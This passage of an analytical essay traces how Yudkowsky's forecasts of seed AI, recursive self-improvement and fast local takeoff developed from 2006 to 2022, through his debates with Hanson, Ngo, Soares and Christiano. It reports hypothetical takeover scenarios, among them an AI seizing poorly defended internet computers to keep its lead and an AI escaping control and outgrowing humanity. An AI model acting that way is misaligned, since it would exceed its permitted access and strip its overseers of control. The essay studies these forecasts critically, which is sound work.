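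But this was not in itself a reason to give up on building a seed AI, since a safe one that came first might still be the best protection against a dangerous one. The recruiting text shows that the institute had not abandoned the idea by mid-decade. LessWrong opened in 2009, and an undated version of its wiki entry on seed AI still listed the institute among the organisations pursuing one. An editor later marked the entry as out of date for that reason. By 2013, when the institute became MIRI, it was working mainly on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe.

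## The prediction of a fast, local takeoff, 2006 to 2011

While the Singularity Institute was still looking for people to program a seed AI, Yudkowsky also began writing for academics. In an email of 4 June headed *Two draft papers* (2006), he circulated his chapters for a book on global catastrophes and asked readers to point out gross mistakes. One chapter became "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Oxford University Press published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It came out in the same year as his debate with Hanson, but it mostly records what he thought two years earlier.

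### From "might" to "probable"

Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast", and he called recursive self-improvement the obvious reason to suspect this. People improve too, by learning and practising, but their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago. Natural selection improves animals, but apart from a few innovations such as sex, it doesn't get better at improving them. An AI could rewrite the code that does its thinking, including the part it uses to rewrite itself. He concluded that it might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold.

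Yudkowsky expected readers to doubt a fast takeoff because AI had a reputation for slow progress, so he drew an analogy to nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Fermi's reactor in Chicago was running. The physicists had added uranium and graphite layer by layer, but once the reactor passed the critical threshold, the speed at which neutrons multiplied didn't depend on how fast it had been built. Yudkowsky argued that people likewise can't infer from the pace of AI research how fast a working AI would improve.

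That is a fair answer to the sceptics, but we can't infer how fast an AI would improve from the speed of neutrons. *Why AI may not foom*, a later post on LessWrong, criticises the comparison because it gives little insight into the time scale.

Yudkowsky also described ways in which an AI could leap ahead, or seem to, without improving itself:

- Natural selection enlarged and adjusted our ancestors' brains gradually, yet their practical abilities leapt once they crossed some threshold. An AI's abilities might leap in the same way even if human programmers made every change to it from outside.
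- A promising prototype might attract $100 million, with which its makers could buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make it anything like a thousand times as intelligent. But by his figures humans have only three times as much brain as chimpanzees, so a modest increase in hardware might go a long way.
- People think of a village idiot and Einstein as far apart, though on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees they are almost at the same point. An AI that improved steadily could look stupid for years and then pass the whole human range in about a month.

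He didn't find the last scenario plausible exactly as he told it, mainly because he didn't expect a self-improving AI to advance slowly at a steady rate. He gave a reason that didn't depend on recursive self-improvement, but made clear that he expected self-improvement to happen.

The word "might" leaves Yudkowsky's own expectation open, but he stated it later in the text. He asked readers to concede for the sake of argument that an AI could make a sudden, large leap, and added in brackets that this seemed to him "also probable in the real world". He gave three reasons why he tended to assume arbitrarily large jumps: it was the conservative assumption, it discouraged people from proposing to build AI without understanding it, and he thought large jumps were probable. The appeal to conservatism repeats the toll-bridge reasoning of *Creating Friendly AI*, and as in 2001, he said that he also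 believed the prediction.

"Probable" is slightly stronger than the "most likely" of 2001 if it means a chance of more than one half. But he claimed less in other ways. In his 2001 scenario, a single seed AI rose by improving itself, whereas the chapter's "probable" covers large jumps from any cause. It also covers only the ability to jump, and he wrote that a Friendly AI might choose to grow more slowly. He declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He wrote that if slow progress had been the dangerous case, he would have demanded plans that still worked when an AI stayed near human level for years.

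Yudkowsky seems to have opened cautiously for academic readers while holding much the same view as before. Like the 2001 book, the chapter gives no date.

### The case he made to Hanson

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. Yudkowsky spread his case over many posts, with digressions on evolution, economics and nanotechnology. In outline, it went like this:

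1. Evolution designed human brains, and brains design technology, but technology has so far done little to redesign brains.
2. An AI that understood its own design could redesign it, so each gain in intelligence would also make it better at finding the next gain. The process of optimisation would fold back on itself.
3. A process like this should either die out quickly or run away. It would take just the right rate of diminishing returns to produce steady growth at a pace people could follow.
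4. Human brains differ only slightly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. Small changes to a mind's design can therefore have enormous effects.
5. What AI researchers lack is mainly a limited number of deep insights, and a small team could find them.
6. The world has far more computing power than an early AI would be using well. As soon as the AI's software improved, it could exploit this surplus, which people in the field call a hardware overhang.
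7. So one project's AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone else caught up.

The third step isn't justified, because any exponent between 0 and 1 in the growth equation produces growth that neither levels off nor explodes. With an exponent of ½ and the pace used earlier, intelligence is about twelve times its starting level after fifty years. Steady growth therefore doesn't require one exact value. Yudkowsky could reply that this growth would still look explosive to humans if the AI's basic pace were fast enough, but then the conclusion depends on the pace, which recursion alone doesn't determine.

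The sixth step combines an AI's ability to use its existing computers more efficiently with its ability to acquire more. In a comment reprinted in his collected debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky added that an AI could make its lead last by seizing the internet's poorly defended computers and then defending them against other AIs.

### What he meant by FOOM

Towards the end of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, listed his positions without arguing for them. He said that this went against his inclination, but that the two debaters had to be clear about what each believed before they could discuss reasons. The list is unusually good evidence of what he expected, because he wrote it to state his views rather than to persuade.

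He believed that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and keep doing so. Its improvements would then cascade until it neared the limits of its current hardware, and its abilities would increase vastly, though he did not put a number on the increase. He thought this would happen by the time an AI was slightly beyond human intelligence and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and "probably considerably before" that. So he still expected strong self-improvement to begin early, as it would in a seed AI.

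He was more exact about time. He compared different lengths of takeoff by counting how many steps a 2-gigahertz processor could perform one after another:

| Length of the takeoff | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| One week | about 10¹⁵ |
| Two years | about 10¹⁷ |
| A century | about 10¹⁹ |

Yudkowsky called the range between a week and a century a narrow window, although people regard the two as hugely different. This implies that humans would experience an AI's improvement as gradual only if its natural pace happened to fall within that window. The argument assumes that the number of processor steps sets the pace. If an AI had to wait for experiments, or for a new model to train, each round of improvement could easily take weeks or months, and the whole process could fall inside the window.

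Yudkowsky wrote that the FOOM would likely be fast by human standards "if it happens at all". This forecast was conditional, and he gave no percentage for the chance of a FOOM. He added that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff, and that a FOOM lasting two years would still "carry the weight".

Two years is too long for a hard takeoff by the usual definitions. Yudkowsky could accept that timescale because he mainly cared whether one AI would get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied in the comments that if people could see the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local FOOM, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

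Other readers saw that speed and locality were connected. One pointed out that the longer a FOOM takes, the more likely it is that another AI is going through its own. Another thought the danger might stay hidden even without much secrecy, because an AI whose progress was accelerating would spend most of the two years looking about as capable as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. That reader may have been right that the public wouldn't be alarmed, but rival researchers following the same ideas could catch up without being alarmed. So Yudkowsky could allow for a slower takeoff only by relying more on secrecy, or on a lead that others couldn't close in two years.

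A reader called Venu asked why Yudkowsky didn't predict that no AI would FOOM, if most never would even when they could modify themselves. Venu also asked how likely an AI designed for some other purpose was to FOOM. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky answered that there was "a pretty small probability" that the first AI to FOOM would be one that nobody had designed to improve itself. He already knew of many people who wanted to cause such an event deliberately.

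This is the clearest sign in the debate that he expected the AI that took off to be a seed AI. But he was predicting which AI would FOOM first, not which would first match humans at most tasks. If a trained network became as capable as a person without runaway self-improvement, his prediction would not be false, but it would be a less useful guide to how powerful AI arrives.

A commenter named Tim doubted that there was a threshold. Programmers had used software to improve code for decades, and some of these tools worked on their own code. He thought machines would gradually take over more of the work as they became more intelligent, so a great deal of automated improvement would happen before humans were no longer involved. Yudkowsky thought Tim was repeating a point he had already made, that compilers gain little from optimising themselves a second time. Tim called that an evasion, which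 was partly fair. The compiler example shows that weak self-improvement can stall, but Tim was asking why strong self-improvement should arrive suddenly when the weak kind had been growing for years. Christiano later built much of his case for a gradual takeoff around a similar question.

### Hanson's tool company

Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November by asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions improving them in secret, sell almost nothing, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

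He thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had heard of any of them. If any small group could have pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team looked like an ideal candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

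Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference to the team if Engelbart had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights rather than one important idea to become effective. These insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, and a group that works alone gives up most of that help.

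Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its own structure. He said he focused mostly on this, differences in design, and the curve of self-optimisation. He believed recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

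Engelbart's team could improve its software but not its members' brains, which were the most important part of the loop. An AI might not have this limitation. But this argument works only if an AI can make large improvements to its own thinking without the thousands of contributions that Hanson thought every complicated technology needed. On this point, Yudkowsky's case for one project pulling ahead depended directly on recursive self-improvement.

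### Faster growth for everyone

Hanson did not expect the future to resemble the present. He had his own chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on the collapse of societies, in which he summarised the history of growth. He saw four periods with very different rates. The last column of this table divides each doubling time into the one before it:

| Period | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up |
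|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | size of the largest brains | 35 million years | – |
| Hunter-gatherers | number of people | 250,000 years | 140 times |
| Farmers | number of people | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | world economic output | 15 years | 67 times |

He left faster periods out of that chapter, which was about collapse. But if another transition made growth 67 to 250 times faster, the world economy would double every three to twelve weeks. The comparison between the growth of brains, populations and economies is rough, and it generalises from only three transitions. Still, those transitions make it hard to assume that a doubling time of 15 years is permanent.

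Hanson cared about how the gains had spread in each transition. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the two groups had little way of sharing what made humans successful. He thought farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them. By the industrial revolution, copying was much easier. Edinburgh gained something from being early but did not take over the world, and even northern Europe's regions needed one another to build things.

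Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, partly because they used shared standards. He listed other factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead, including whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, and whether firms need supplies from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. They disagreed mainly about which factors would matter most when the product was an AI.

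Hanson also thought that brain emulations, the uploads of Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, might come before a seed AI. Engineers could in principle make one by scanning a brain in fine detail, without understanding intelligence well enough to program a mind. An emulation would also start with the education and skills of the person scanned, so it wouldn't have to learn everything from scratch. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, considered whether emulations could start a hard takeoff themselves. If Hanson was right about the order, though, the world would have changed enormously before anyone switched on a seed AI.

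Hanson disputed that a single system would start small, improve itself within weeks, and outgrow the rest of the world. He did not deny that machines would eventually improve themselves, or that growth could become much faster.

### A brain in a box

In 2010, between the two debates, the institute published a short statement of its case for outsiders, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. Its abstract begins with Good's argument and describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had advised writers to keep the feedback loop out of introductory articles. The institute now used the loop to explain the danger to newcomers, although the loop was also still the event it existed to prepare for.

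On 29 June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Someone could accept this proposition about locality without believing that a takeoff would take any particular length of time.

Yudkowsky told the audience that humans with computer implants could also start an intelligence explosion, by designing better implants. But he thought the purest and fastest kind was likely to be "an AI rewriting its own source code". He joked that the Singularity Institute should have called itself the Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions.

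He then described how he and his colleagues "tend to visualize" it, as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small programming team, much like the ones then trying to build general AI, makes some deep discoveries and combines them with published research. The team works in its basement for a while and produces an AI intelligent enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky introduced this as how events were "likely to go down", so he meant it as more than a convenient example. But "tend to visualize" is less precise than a probability, and he did not say how much his confidence depended on the details.

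Hanson agreed that the scenario was possible and was happy for people to work on it. He said his "only dispute" was about its probability. Some people considered it the most likely outcome, while he thought it a small chance worth protecting against. He compared it to the fictional Captain Nemo inventing submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with a few companions on an island, when no isolated group has ever invented so much.

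### Architecture and content

Yudkowsky and Hanson then discussed what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design that enables a mind to learn. Hanson emphasised content, the vast number of facts, skills and strategies it contains. As an analogy, he asked the audience to imagine someone building a better-planned New York in the desert. Its roads and pipes might be excellent, but few people would move there, because a city is useful mainly for the people already in it and the things they do.

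Yudkowsky argued that the human genome is too small for the brain's design to be as complicated as Windows Vista, then a recent Microsoft operating system. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, he said, and at least 90 per cent of that is junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the whole body. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as important as the modern mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He was sure they needed more than one and fewer than a thousand, and thought a hundred was probably too many.

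The genome argument shows that a compact design can produce a human brain, but not that the design is enough by itself, because an adult brain also contains decades of learning, much of it from other people. Yudkowsky did have evidence that design matters, since chimpanzees don't become scientists however they grow up. Hanson accepted that something special had happened to humans but thought it was probably the ability to share culture. He wanted to know how many more such changes were available. The basement AI would need enough of them to outcompete a world that had been accumulating knowledge for thousands of years. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

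Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human. He said it could do as much thinking in eight hours as people had done since Socrates, though the correct figure is nearer 21 hours. Hanson replied that other people had fast computers in their basements too, so speed couldn't explain why one of them would win.

Yudkowsky then suggested separating the question of whether such an advantage was possible from the question of whether only one project would have it. He also accepted that an AI would need a lot of content, but thought it could get this from the internet if its architecture let it learn quickly. This is a better answer to Hanson than the genome argument. The AI would not have to rediscover everything humans knew, and if its programmers had made it a fast enough learner, it would not have to improve itself either. But rival teams could download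 the same material, so the leader would still need something they couldn't easily copy.

### How much depended on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement supported some of Yudkowsky's conclusions in these years much more heavily than others:

| Conclusion | Other support he gave | If AI does not improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI can far exceed humans | fast hardware; the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains | mostly unaffected |
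| Its abilities may jump suddenly | the jump in human evolution; buying more computers | weaker, but still possible |
| The rise takes two years or less | fast hardware; learning from the internet | much weaker |
| One project gets far ahead | a few deep insights; secrecy; seizing computers | weaker |
| The first AI to FOOM is one designed to improve itself | none | false |

The human jump is his best evidence for a leap without self-improvement, and in the chapter he explicitly applied it to an AI that programmers were improving from outside. It may show that a gradual change in design can suddenly produce new abilities. But the jump took tens of thousands of years, so it can't show that the whole change in an AI would take weeks.

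To argue that the takeoff would be local, Yudkowsky needed a reason why other projects wouldn't catch up with the leader. Secrecy and a few rare insights could provide one, as could seizing most of the world's spare computers. Hanson had reasonable replies to each, chiefly that ideas leak and that rival teams use the same kinds of machine. Self-improvement gave the leader an advantage that could keep growing while the others worked, and Yudkowsky relied on it to explain why an AI project would do better than Engelbart. He wrote in 2017 that most of his argument for FOOM in the debate had been about self-improvement.

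Yudkowsky's practical advice depended less on recursive self-improvement. In the chapter he argued that researchers had to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built a general AI, because a sudden jump might leave no time to solve it afterwards. That argument applies whatever causes the jump. His criticism of the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed using a trained neural network to recognise human happiness and guide an AI's goals, doesn't require self-improvement either. Yudkowsky warned that the AI might behave well while it was weak, since it could only produce smiling faces by helping people, but might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces once it was powerful enough. The AI would have to become much more powerful than it was during training, but this could happen either because it rewrote itself or because its makers enlarged it.

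The technical solution he wanted was more closely tied to seed AI. In his 2008 list, a Friendly AI would come with a guarantee that its values would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications", which would be a strange requirement unless he expected the AI to rewrite itself.

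## The claim that self-improvement was an illustration, and the replies

By 2021 the most capable AI systems were trained networks that had never rewritten their own code, and critics had begun to ask what this implied about Yudkowsky's judgement. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the question on 14 September that year, in a long written conversation about AI risk. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on the idea that a powerful AI would be a consequentialist, meaning it would choose its actions by predicting their results. He suspected that Yudkowsky had made the same kind of mistake about recursive self-improvement.

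Ngo said the early writings "focused too much on a very powerful abstraction, of recursively applied optimisation" and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become messier in the real world. He also thought Christiano had strong arguments that AI would make substantial progress before self-improvement drove a takeoff. In *3rd discussion* (2021), a summary that Yudkowsky had not yet checked, Ngo wrote that this mattered because Yudkowsky had predicted dramatic jumps, "without much of an intermediate period during which we can learn and prepare".

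When Soares and Bensinger defended Yudkowsky the following year, they paraphrased Ngo as asking why he had spent so much time on self-improvement, and whether that was a sign of poor reasoning about AI. Ngo did think Yudkowsky had focused on it too much, but he mainly objected to what the idea left out. If the early writers had many doubters to answer, that explains why they wrote so much about self-improvement, but not why they expected so little time between weak and overwhelming AI.

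### Yudkowsky's own account

Yudkowsky accepted that he had been mistaken. He told Ngo that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments changing his mind, but that deep learning had changed it a lot. In the debate with Hanson he had concentrated on "an interesting way that AI capabilities could scale", which was also his strongest argument against Hanson's objections. He had missed that those objections might fail earlier for a more boring reason, which was that researchers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. That approach was not well known in 2008.

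He compared himself to a company that prepares for the exciting problem of serving a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. The company may have been right about how to serve a million users, and he thought his own argument was similarly correct but about the wrong subject.

Ngo replied that an argument like this assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will make it much less relevant, and that with this premise included the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. He therefore conceded Ngo's point about forecasting. A claim about what self-improving AI would do can be true and still poorly predict which developments will matter first.

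He also blamed the debate's audience for "nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments", which led him to think about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade these readers. He neglected the possibility that reality might be more extreme than his own position. This gives some support to the illustration reading, since it means he stressed self-improvement partly because of whom he was arguing with.

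Later in the conversation he said he thought Ngo had mistaken "the point where the other person got stuck" for his central belief. He said he "was always claiming" that self-improvement would let a sufficiently capable AI go much further, and that he had not presented self-improvement as the way AI would reach "human-level generality".

His early texts contradict this. The seed AI he described in 1999 and 2002 was supposed to start improving itself while still well below human level, and in 2008 he still expected strong self-improvement to begin early. He consistently claimed that self-improvement would take AI far past humans, but for at least nine years he also expected it to help AI reach human level.

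In the preface to his first published conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked people to report that he had sketched a scenario on a certain date, rather than call it his main scenario. He said such labels were often wrong guesses about what he thought. This is a good rule for the early texts too, and it means that what he wrote in 1999, 2002 and 2008 is better evidence than what he remembered in 2021.

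In 2021 Yudkowsky still predicted runaway self-improvement, but starting from an AI that was already very capable. He told Ngo that if people lose control of a sufficiently smart AI, "it will FOOM", and that this remained extremely relevant to planning.

In another exchange from late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that AI might gain capability quickly "well before anything like a FOOM started". He thought this made it more plausible that people could spend a while with interesting AI that was not yet superintelligent, though he wasn't sure it would help. This allows for the intermediate period that Ngo had said was missing, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to last long. In November he added a note to the September transcript saying he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could dramatically increase world output and people used it to do so.

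His reasons had changed too, and the new ones did not require an AI to have redesigned itself. He told Ngo that he expected AI's abilities to scale quickly. He also said that regulation would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, since regulation already prevented people from using much of the technology they had. But he thought it would not stop nanomachines from eating the biosphere.

### Soares's argument step by step

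Soares outlined the 2022 post and edited it after Bensinger had expanded it. He wrote that he had recently heard the criticism three times, including from people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The reply by Soares and Bensinger can be set out as five steps:

1. Around 2008, most people either ignored advanced AI, thought it couldn't get far beyond humans, or thought growth would continue much as before.
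2. Recursive self-improvement is a correct argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get far beyond humans.
3. That was the "weighty conclusion" of the early writing, rather than "expect seed AI".
4. AI then surpassed human knowledge in some areas without redesigning itself.
5. So the argument was "super conservative", and events have vindicated it.

The post names two people in support of the first step, and neither fits well. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised the singularity by extrapolating trends in computing, expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans. According to Soares, Kurzweil thought computers would keep improving at their familiar rate even after AI could contribute to AI research. Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast progress would then be.

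Soares describes Hanson as claiming that "the power is in the culture", so superintelligences couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. Hanson did emphasise shared culture, but he accepted that machines would improve themselves and that economic growth might speed up enormously. Christiano pointed this out in the comments. He recalled that Hanson speculated in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world of brain emulations, that AI systems able to double their own productivity in weeks might appear within a few years of the first emulations.

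Kurzweil and Hanson therefore accepted the weak conclusion, that AI would eventually far exceed humans, but disputed that this would happen abruptly or in one place. To persuade them of the strong conclusion, Yudkowsky needed to argue from self-improvement and show that it would be fast.

Soares gives better evidence about the wider audience. He joined the field in 2013 or 2014, and says the common claims then were that human-level AI was impossible, that it wouldn't exceed humans by much, and that it would naturally be good. Someone who believed that AI wouldn't exceed humans by much would have learned something important from even the weak conclusion.

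The second and third steps depend heavily on the word "rapidly". Soares states the weighty conclusion as "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust". Later in the post, he leaves out "rapidly" and says the argument was that AI would be able to exceed humans by a great deal. Self-improvement is only one of several ways to reach that weaker conclusion, and the speed of computer hardware might be enough by itself. Rapid improvement requires high returns and short rounds.

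A commenter called DragonGod similarly objected that a hard takeoff doesn't follow from recursive self-improvement unless each further investment of intelligence yields more than the last, which nobody had established. Even if it did, the AI's power over the world might not grow in proportion. For example, each further gain in predictive accuracy tends to take much more effort than the one before. Requiring increasing returns is stricter than necessary, since a fast enough process can look explosive to people even with constant returns. But DragonGod was right that a lower-bound argument works only if the route it describes is sufficient, and nobody had shown that it was sufficient for a rapid rise.

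Another reader agreed that nobody had publicly made a convincing case for increasing returns, but feared that publishing one would amount to telling people how to build a self-improving AI. That fear might justify secrecy, but it gives outsiders no reason to accept the conclusion.

Soares also uses "conservative" to mean that the argument claimed less than what later happened, which differs from the engineer's sense in *Creating Friendly AI*. A forecaster who assumed rapid self-improvement was being bold by the standards of Yudkowsky's 2001 table.

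### What Soares conceded

Soares and Bensinger do not deny that Yudkowsky made a forecast. As Soares understands it, seed AI was Yudkowsky's "top guess" before deep learning. He doubts that Yudkowsky was certain of it in 2003, but thinks Yudkowsky considered it quite likely. Soares denies, however, that this guess was the main reason for all the discussion of self-improvement around 2008. He acknowledges that he "wasn't here in that era" and that the post might sound like revisionism.

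He also thinks it fair to say that MIRI was slow to realise how far deep learning might go. He recalls that MIRI began taking it much more seriously in 2013 but doubted that it would be the first method to reach general AI. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, he put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI at between 10 and 40 per cent. He gives more credit to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who made early, narrow predictions that turned out to be right.

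Soares's range suggests that in 2015 he still thought general AI would probably come from some other approach. But it doesn't mean he gave seed AI the remaining 60 to 90 per cent, since other methods were also possible.

He responded to people who thought the early writers should have ignored anyone who couldn't see the obvious. He said that what is obvious varies from person to person, and suggested that sensible people might now accept the old arguments largely because somebody had once spelled them out. He also doubted that everyone in machine learning had accepted them even by 2022. This is a reasonable defence of making the argument, whatever the early writers expected to happen.

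Soares no longer treated self-improvement as necessary for an AI catastrophe, though he still thought it entirely plausible that the first general AI would get a big boost from working on its own design. If its mind was complicated and untidy, it might learn to build nanotechnology and kill everyone before it understood itself well enough to improve.

### Two texts for outsiders

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote their 2012 survey for an academic volume about the singularity, so it is good evidence of what the institute told people who did not already share its views. They argued that there was a substantial chance that humans would create human-level AI before 2100, and that if this happened, there was a good chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to vastly superhuman AI.

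This argument is conditional and starts from human-level AI of any kind. The survey also lists advantages that almost any digital mind would have, such as running on more hardware, sending signals faster than neurons do, and copying itself. Editing its own code is only one item on the list. A reader could reject seed AI and still find reasons in the survey to expect AI to far exceed humans.

In 2013, Yudkowsky summarised MIRI's case in "Five Theses, Two Lemmas, and a Couple of Strategic Implications", a short post on its website. According to Soares and Bensinger, it lists the main mistakes of people who thought like Kurzweil. The thesis about an intelligence explosion is that a sufficiently smart AI could make large gains quickly and reinvest them. It might improve its own algorithms, or buy or steal a lot of computing time. The other four theses are about what an AI would want and how hard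 it is to specify what people value, and they don't depend on how the AI became intelligent.

Both texts support Soares on the logical role of self-improvement. They present it as something that happens once an AI is already capable, and they mention other ways an AI could gain power. Yudkowsky described his position the same way in 2021. But the texts date from 2012 and 2013, just before Soares arrived, and he used his memories of that time to help explain writing from around 2008.

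The early writers also treated self-improvement as more than an example. Muehlhauser and Salamon ended with recommendations for making a controlled intelligence explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one. They would have had little reason to offer these if they had used the explosion only to help readers imagine powerful AI.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano focused more on what MIRI believed in 2022 than on what it had believed in 2008. He commented under the post that self-improvement didn't seem to be "a cheap lower bound argument", because MIRI appeared to think that the "normal, boring" future wouldn't happen.

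Christiano's evidence was MIRI's attitude to "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI systems safe when they are built with roughly the methods already in use. Soares and Yudkowsky were dismissive of such work. Christiano thought their dismissiveness would be strange if they saw a 50 per cent chance that ordinary training would still be producing the crucial improvements at the crucial time, because the work would then have an even chance of applying to the systems that mattered. He concluded that they must be confident in a different future, and that self-improvement was an important part of it.

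This applies the earlier test of commitment to what people decline to work on. Someone who uses self-improvement only as a lower bound can be unsure how AI will develop, and so has reason to prepare for several possibilities.

Christiano contrasted the future he expected with the one he thought MIRI had in mind:

| Question | Christiano's expectation | What he took MIRI to expect |
|---|---|---|
| When does AI surpass people at AI research? | Around the time it surpasses them at other skilled work | While people still do most research and the world looks much as it does now |
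| What speeds up progress? | Gradual automation, over years | Crossing a threshold, perhaps because of one innovation |
| What do the AI's improvements look like? | Ordinary research that firms can share | Changes so unlike modern research that other laboratories can't use them |

He guessed, with 50 per cent confidence, that AI would surpass humans at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it did so at AI research, though he admitted that he had made up the range. He expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about a trillion. If he was right, the world would have plenty of warning.

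He also thought that asking whether *k* was above 1 was too simple to be useful. Even a very weak system might find more than one further improvement for each one it makes, so the important questions are how long the improvements take and how big they are. The slow growth in Fermi's reactor illustrates this.

Christiano traced MIRI's picture partly to Yudkowsky's old idea of a "codic cortex", which might make an AI a superb programmer while it was still weak at everything else. By 2022 AI systems had learned to write code, but in much the same style as humans and with the same tools. He saw no sign that they would reach human level at programming long before they reached it elsewhere.

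### Thresholds without self-improvement

In a brief reply while travelling, Soares agreed that he didn't expect Christiano's boring future, but said his alternative was "not particularly founded on" recursive self-improvement. He said natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold, after which a different process made them vastly more capable without their redesigning their own brains. He expected AI to go through similar shocks.

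Self-improvement could make such a shock bigger, he wrote, but it would be easier to start in a clean mind than in "a huge opaque model". He said it might not matter until after the period of greatest danger, but his median guess was still that some self-modification would be involved. If it wasn't, he would conclude that the AI's mind had been too untidy for it to be worthwhile.

He then offered a correction to the history, guessing that he, Yudkowsky or both had been "conflating RSI thresholds with other critical thresholds", and apologised for the confusion. A trained network can become generally intelligent without starting to redesign itself, or the reverse. Someone who treats the two thresholds as one expects both to happen at about the same time, and has no reason to ask which of them makes the AI powerful.

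Christiano had inferred correctly that Soares expected a very different future, but he was wrong about how much of that expectation depended on self-improvement. Soares had kept much of the strong conclusion but replaced the argument for it. The new argument needs its own evidence, and the success of AI without self-improvement doesn't necessarily provide it, because a network might far surpass humans through many modest steps without ever crossing a sharp threshold.

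Christiano asked whether the belief in thresholds rested mainly on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Another participant gave several reasons for the belief. Understanding often arrives suddenly, when many facts start to make sense together. Starting a new field of science is a bigger change than improving an old one. People also didn't need to evolve separate abilities for astrophysics and biochemistry, and all the sciences appeared within a few decades or centuries, so an AI that could do one science might soon be able to do them all.

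That is good evidence that a single kind of mind can do many sciences. It is weaker evidence of speed, because the sciences took a long time to develop even after people had brains capable of them. The participant also needs to claim that an AI would do the same work much faster than people did.

Other commenters still used self-improvement in arguments about safety. One had recently met several people who proposed building a supposedly safe AI, only as intelligent as humans, and using it to solve the alignment problem. The commenter replied that such an AI wouldn't necessarily stay at that level. People already try to make themselves smarter with drugs, and an AI would probably have more success because code and chips are easier to improve than brains.

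A second commenter doubted that it would be much easier, because trained networks are hard to improve for much the same reasons as brains. A third replied that an AI could at least try things. It could immediately start testing a network like its own with 80 per cent more neurons in each layer, whereas a person who wanted a brain like that would first need decades of bioengineering. The second commenter thought the strongest argument was that people could copy an AI once they had trained it. Another participant thought a team of copies, each capable of graduate-level biology, could be extremely dangerous even at the human level.

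### The plan to build one

The most direct challenge to Soares's history came from a LessWrong reviewer who thought that Soares and Bensinger had given "a somewhat inaccurate view of the past". The reviewer pointed out that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. As evidence, the reviewer quoted the institute's website from about 2006, where it sought money for the project, and Yudkowsky's 2011 description of a brain in a box in a basement. The institute had discussed self-improvement at least partly because it planned to create it.

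Yudkowsky said much the same in a video that appeared online in 2011. He said that as a research fellow of the institute he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI, and then "go and actually build one". The video may have been recorded earlier, but it suggests that he still intended this some years after the recruiting text of about 2005. He didn't explicitly say that it would be a seed AI, though this was the kind of Friendly AI he had been designing.

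The reviewer overstated what Soares had denied. According to the review, Soares thought the institute had not considered seed AI a particularly likely future, but in the post he calls it Yudkowsky's top guess. The review's criticism of what the post omits is stronger. Soares explains the attention to self-improvement by describing the people the institute was trying to convince. He never mentions that the institute had raised money and looked for programmers to build a self-improving AI, which was a major reason for the early writing.

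### Different questions about different years

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions:

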